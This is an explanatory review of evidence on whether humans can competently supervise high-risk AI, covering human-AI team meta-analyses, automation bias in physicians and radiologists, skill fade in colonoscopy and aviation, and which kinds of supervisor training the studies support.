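European law will require the people who oversee high-risk AI to be competent, but it does not define a test of competence. Accidents and near misses in other fields suggest that a supervisor needs four things. The first is subject expertise, the ability to do the task itself, such as reading a mammogram. The second is system literacy, which is knowing how a particular system fails. The third is attention, which means noticing that something needs checking while there is still time. The fourth is authority to intervene, which includes the power to overrule the machine and enough time to use it.

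Most experiments on people who supervise AI deal with expertise, system literacy or attention. Strength in one of these does not make up for a lack of another. Uber's test driver in Tempe knew her car and the route but was not watching the road. The Lion Air pilots were paying attention, but nobody had told them about the system that was pushing the plane's nose down. The experiments usually measure scores on written cases, in simulators or on quizzes, and only a few measure what happened to patients.

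### Does adding a person help?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. The table gives the average differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores vary. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

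| Comparison | Average difference |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, compared with the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone was better than the person | −0.54 |

AI usually helped people, but adding a person to a stronger AI usually made the result worse. Two tasks from one of the experiments suggest why. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. People would also have scored 69% by following the AI in a random 78% of cases and their own judgement in the rest, so they may have had no idea when the AI was wrong. When identifying birds, people scored 81% alone, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Choosing at random between their own answers and the AI's would have scored at most 81%, so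 these people must have had some sense of which answer to trust.

These results are a historical baseline, since the AI systems are now several years old. Researchers also chose the tasks, which may not resemble real work. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance, as Zerilli and colleagues recommend, and they produced too few results to show whether that works better.

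Most participants also had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases without practice. When the AI explained its answers but participants received no feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended to do better (+0.30), although the data are also compatible with no benefit.

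None of these experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so the difference may have another cause. If feedback does matter, some jobs are much better suited to supervision than others. A developer can find out within minutes that an agent's code fails, but a radiologist who wrongly agrees with an AI that a mammogram is normal may not find out for two years, if ever.

Newer trials with language models have mostly tested doctors on written cases. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 American physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. Physicians with the model scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. Chance could easily explain the difference between the two groups of physicians.

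A later trial found a much larger benefit. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that 58 physicians in Pakistan scored 71.4% with GPT-4o and 42.6% with conventional resources. The model alone scored 11.5 percentage points higher than the physicians who used it. However, physicians did better than the AI in 31% of cases, according to LUMS, the Lahore university that led the research. These cases involved warning signs and contextual details that the AI seems to have missed. A doctor who could recognise such cases and left the others to the AI would do better than a doctor or the AI working alone.

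All the physicians in the Pakistani trial, including the comparison group, had taken a 20-hour course on using AI. The result is therefore weak evidence for such courses, though the trial's report presents it as support for them. The benefit may be larger than in the American trial because the Pakistani physicians scored much lower without AI and so had more to gain. The two trials also used different versions of the model.

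The best field evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish mammography trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to the usual reading by two radiologists. Sánchez reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76 without it). The German study of Vara's software could not yet count these cancers, which include ones that everyone missed at screening. MASAI shows that AI helped the radiologists, but it cannot show how much they added to the AI because it had no group in which the AI decided alone.

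None of these trials used the strongest models of late 2026. As models improve, the AI alone will be better at more tasks, and in the older experiments adding a person did the most harm on such tasks.

### Does AI training protect against automation bias?

In a 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both experts and novices and concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Most of the research they reviewed involved aviation and simulated control rooms, not modern AI. A later experiment with radiologists, led by Dratsch and described by Sánchez, suggests that expertise reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

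Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale after seeing a rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written these ratings themselves. The first 10 ratings were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the "AI" was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
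| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI's advice was correct, the radiologists' scores barely varied with experience, so a test using only correct advice would have made all three groups look equally competent. The very experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice more than twice as often as beginners, but still gave the wrong rating in over half of those cases. The AI gave wrong advice far more often than a real product would, and no patient's care depended on the radiologists' answers.

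*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation study, found an even larger benefit from experience. More senior radiology trainees had about 91% lower odds of automation bias than junior ones. The study included only 20 trainees, who worked from written descriptions of breast images rather than the images themselves.

An AI system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which 10 British breast-screening readers examined 60 sets of images with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI failed to mark, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. These experts could find most of those cancers unaided. They paid less attention when they had the AI, so teaching them more about breast cancer would probably not have helped. The sample was small, and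 the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors.

The most direct test of people with AI training is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. It included 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half of the physicians received the model's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

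Physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% on average, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. That figure averages all six cases, but the flawed advice contained errors in only three. If the other three were unaffected, physicians with flawed advice scored about 28 points lower, on average, on the cases where it was wrong. They were free to ignore the recommendations, but about 70% of participants consulted them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

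A 20-hour course did not make these physicians immune to bad advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped. Untrained physicians might also have lost 28 points, or they might have lost 50. Measuring the course's effect would take a trial with four groups, in which trained and untrained physicians each receive either sound or flawed advice.

Information about the particular case may work better than a general warning. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, 72 physicians with AI training considered six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and an accuracy score, which was the average rating from three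 other language models. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true benefit could be from about 1 to 14 points.

The trial does not show whether the general figure or the case-by-case rating made the difference. The researchers planted the errors, which other models may detect more easily than errors ChatGPT makes by itself. The other models may also share some of ChatGPT's mistakes, and a physician who sees a green light next to a shared mistake could trust it even more.

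### Do skills fade?

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses were concerned about losing skills by relying too much on AI. The strongest evidence that relying on AI erodes skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI software draws a box around suspicious tissue on the screen. One measure of the doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

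Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI, before and after their four Polish centres introduced AI software. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the introduction and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in 39 more patients in the second period.

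Chance is unlikely to explain so large a fall, but the study was observational, and other things may have changed along with the software. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the clinics may have been busier at that time of year. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for some differences between patients, and the fall remained, but they could not adjust for differences they had not measured. They also had no comparison group of similar clinics without AI. A lower detection rate is also an indirect measure of harm, because the study did not follow patients to see who developed cancer.

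A prospective trial in Norway did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
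|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. When they no longer had it, they did neither better nor worse than at the start, after Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between patients. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in some examinations while the researchers measured them in others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect could disappear once the AI is gone. Another possible explanation is that the experienced Norwegian doctors never relied on AI, since they found no more polyps with it than without it.

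The Norwegian trial also does not rule out a modest loss, since the range of uncertainty for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, too few to say much about them individually. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that detection without AI held steady after doctors started using the software, and an editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. But doctors also gain ordinary experience over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI.

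Airline pilots have relied on automation for much longer. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation switched off. The pilots' skills in scanning instruments and controlling the aircraft were a little rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks normally left to the automation, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising a failed instrument.

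Bainbridge had expected both knowledge and skill at the controls to fade. Casner's results suggest that physical skills last longer than the mental skills a supervisor needs to keep track of the situation. Pilots who said they followed the flight closely while the autopilot was flying tended to keep these mental skills better. The study did not measure the same pilots before they began to use automation, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. It also took place in a simulator and did not measure accidents.

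### Do beginners still learn?

Someone who learns a job with AI from the start may never acquire the skill a supervisor needs. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 software developers, most of them junior, who completed short tasks with a programming library that was new to them. Half of the developers, chosen at random, had an AI assistant for the tasks. All of them then took a test on the library without AI.

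Developers who had used AI scored about 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who had not. The gap was largest on questions about finding and fixing errors, the skill that a person supervising a coding agent needs most. The developers who had used AI finished slightly sooner, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Developers who asked the assistant to explain ideas scored better on the quiz than those who let it write most of the code. But the developers chose their own approach, and people who ask for explanations may be keener to learn. The quiz came immediately after a single session, so it could not measure what the developers remembered a month later or whether they went on to approve more faulty code at work.

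This trial gives stronger evidence of cause than the Polish study because it assigned access to AI at random. But it measured answers to a quiz, while the Polish study measured performance on real patients. The problems they describe also differ. A doctor whose detection rate drops may recover it with practice, whereas a developer who never learned to find errors has no earlier skill to regain. The developer's employer may not notice as long as the AI's code works.

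### What kind of training works?

The four options for training supervisors range from a general course on AI to practice in doing the job without it. The experiments support some better than others, and no study has compared all four.

| Training | Closest evidence | What researchers measured | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| General AI course | Physicians still followed wrong advice after 20 hours | Scores on written cases | No untrained group |
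| Instruction on a particular system | People who were only told that an aid could fail checked it less than people who had seen it fail | Checking in a simulator | No group without a warning |
| Practice with the system's failures | People who had seen the aid fail checked it more | Checking in a simulator | 24 participants |
| Regular unaided practice | Polish doctors found fewer adenomas even though they still did some examinations without AI | Detection in real patients | Nobody varied the amount of practice |

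The evidence on instruction and on practice with failures comes from one experiment. In *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008), Bahner and colleagues had 24 people run a simulated life-support system, with a computer aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. All learned that the aid could make mistakes. Half also experienced some of its mistakes during training.

To check the aid's diagnosis properly, participants had to look up certain readings before accepting it. Those who had seen the aid fail looked up more of these readings, but not all of them. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the participants who acted on it were generally those who had checked least. The experiment was too small to establish whether practice with failures also makes people less likely to act on a wrong diagnosis.

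The result suggests that people need to see a system go wrong, not just hear that it can. Reactor operators already practise handling faults on simulators, and after 2003 the US Army began to teach Patriot crews about their system's misclassifications. A bank could show loan officers old applications that its scoring system had judged wrongly. The examples have to come from the system in use, because a person who has learned how one system fails may look for the wrong errors in another. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a similar pilot, in which medical students heard a lecture on AI's limits and then practised with a chatbot.

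To counter skill loss, Mitchell and colleagues propose that supervisors regularly do the underlying task without AI, or alternate between assisted and unassisted versions of it. They base this proposal on other research, and the Polish study gives a reason to doubt that such practice is enough. The 19 doctors still performed 648 examinations without the software in the three months after it arrived, or about 34 each, yet their detection rate fell. If the AI caused the fall, occasional unaided work did not prevent it.

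Unaided practice may fall short because it lacks feedback. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma during an unaided examination normally never finds out, and so can't learn from the mistake. Practice on recorded cases with known answers would provide that feedback. Berger and colleagues' findings also support this approach, as does the Army researchers' advice that instructors explain why each decision was right or wrong, but nobody has tested practice with feedback on people who supervise AI.

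The evidence for general AI courses is the weakest, although they are the easiest way to meet the European duty to support AI literacy. They may still be worthwhile for people who would otherwise misuse a chatbot or avoid using one, but employers have little reason to treat a course certificate as proof that someone can catch a system's errors.

Training can build subject expertise and system literacy, but it cannot ensure attention, which depends heavily on how long people watch, how rarely anything happens and what else they have to do. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend teaching people to recognise when their attention is flagging. Breaks and shorter shifts are more dependable, because tired people may misjudge how tired they are.

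A supervisor's authority depends entirely on the employer. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the person who checks an AI's output should not benefit from approving it, and that employers should drop productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The experiments barely tested this, because participants could reject the AI's advice and lose nothing. They also had plenty of time. The physicians in the trial with flawed advice had more than 12 minutes per case, while radiologists in the German screening study often took only seconds over an exam tagged normal. People at work may therefore catch fewer errors than people in these trials.

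Experiments rely on simulations partly because real errors are rare. Suppose a hospital wanted to test whether practice with failures raises the share of AI errors that its staff catch from 50% to 60%. By a standard calculation, it would need about 390 errors in each of two groups to have a good chance of detecting the improvement. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, each group would have to review about 19,500 cases, and someone would have to check the right answer to each. Planting known errors among the real cases, similar to those the system makes, would greatly reduce the number of cases needed. It would also show an employer which supervisors have stopped looking for errors.
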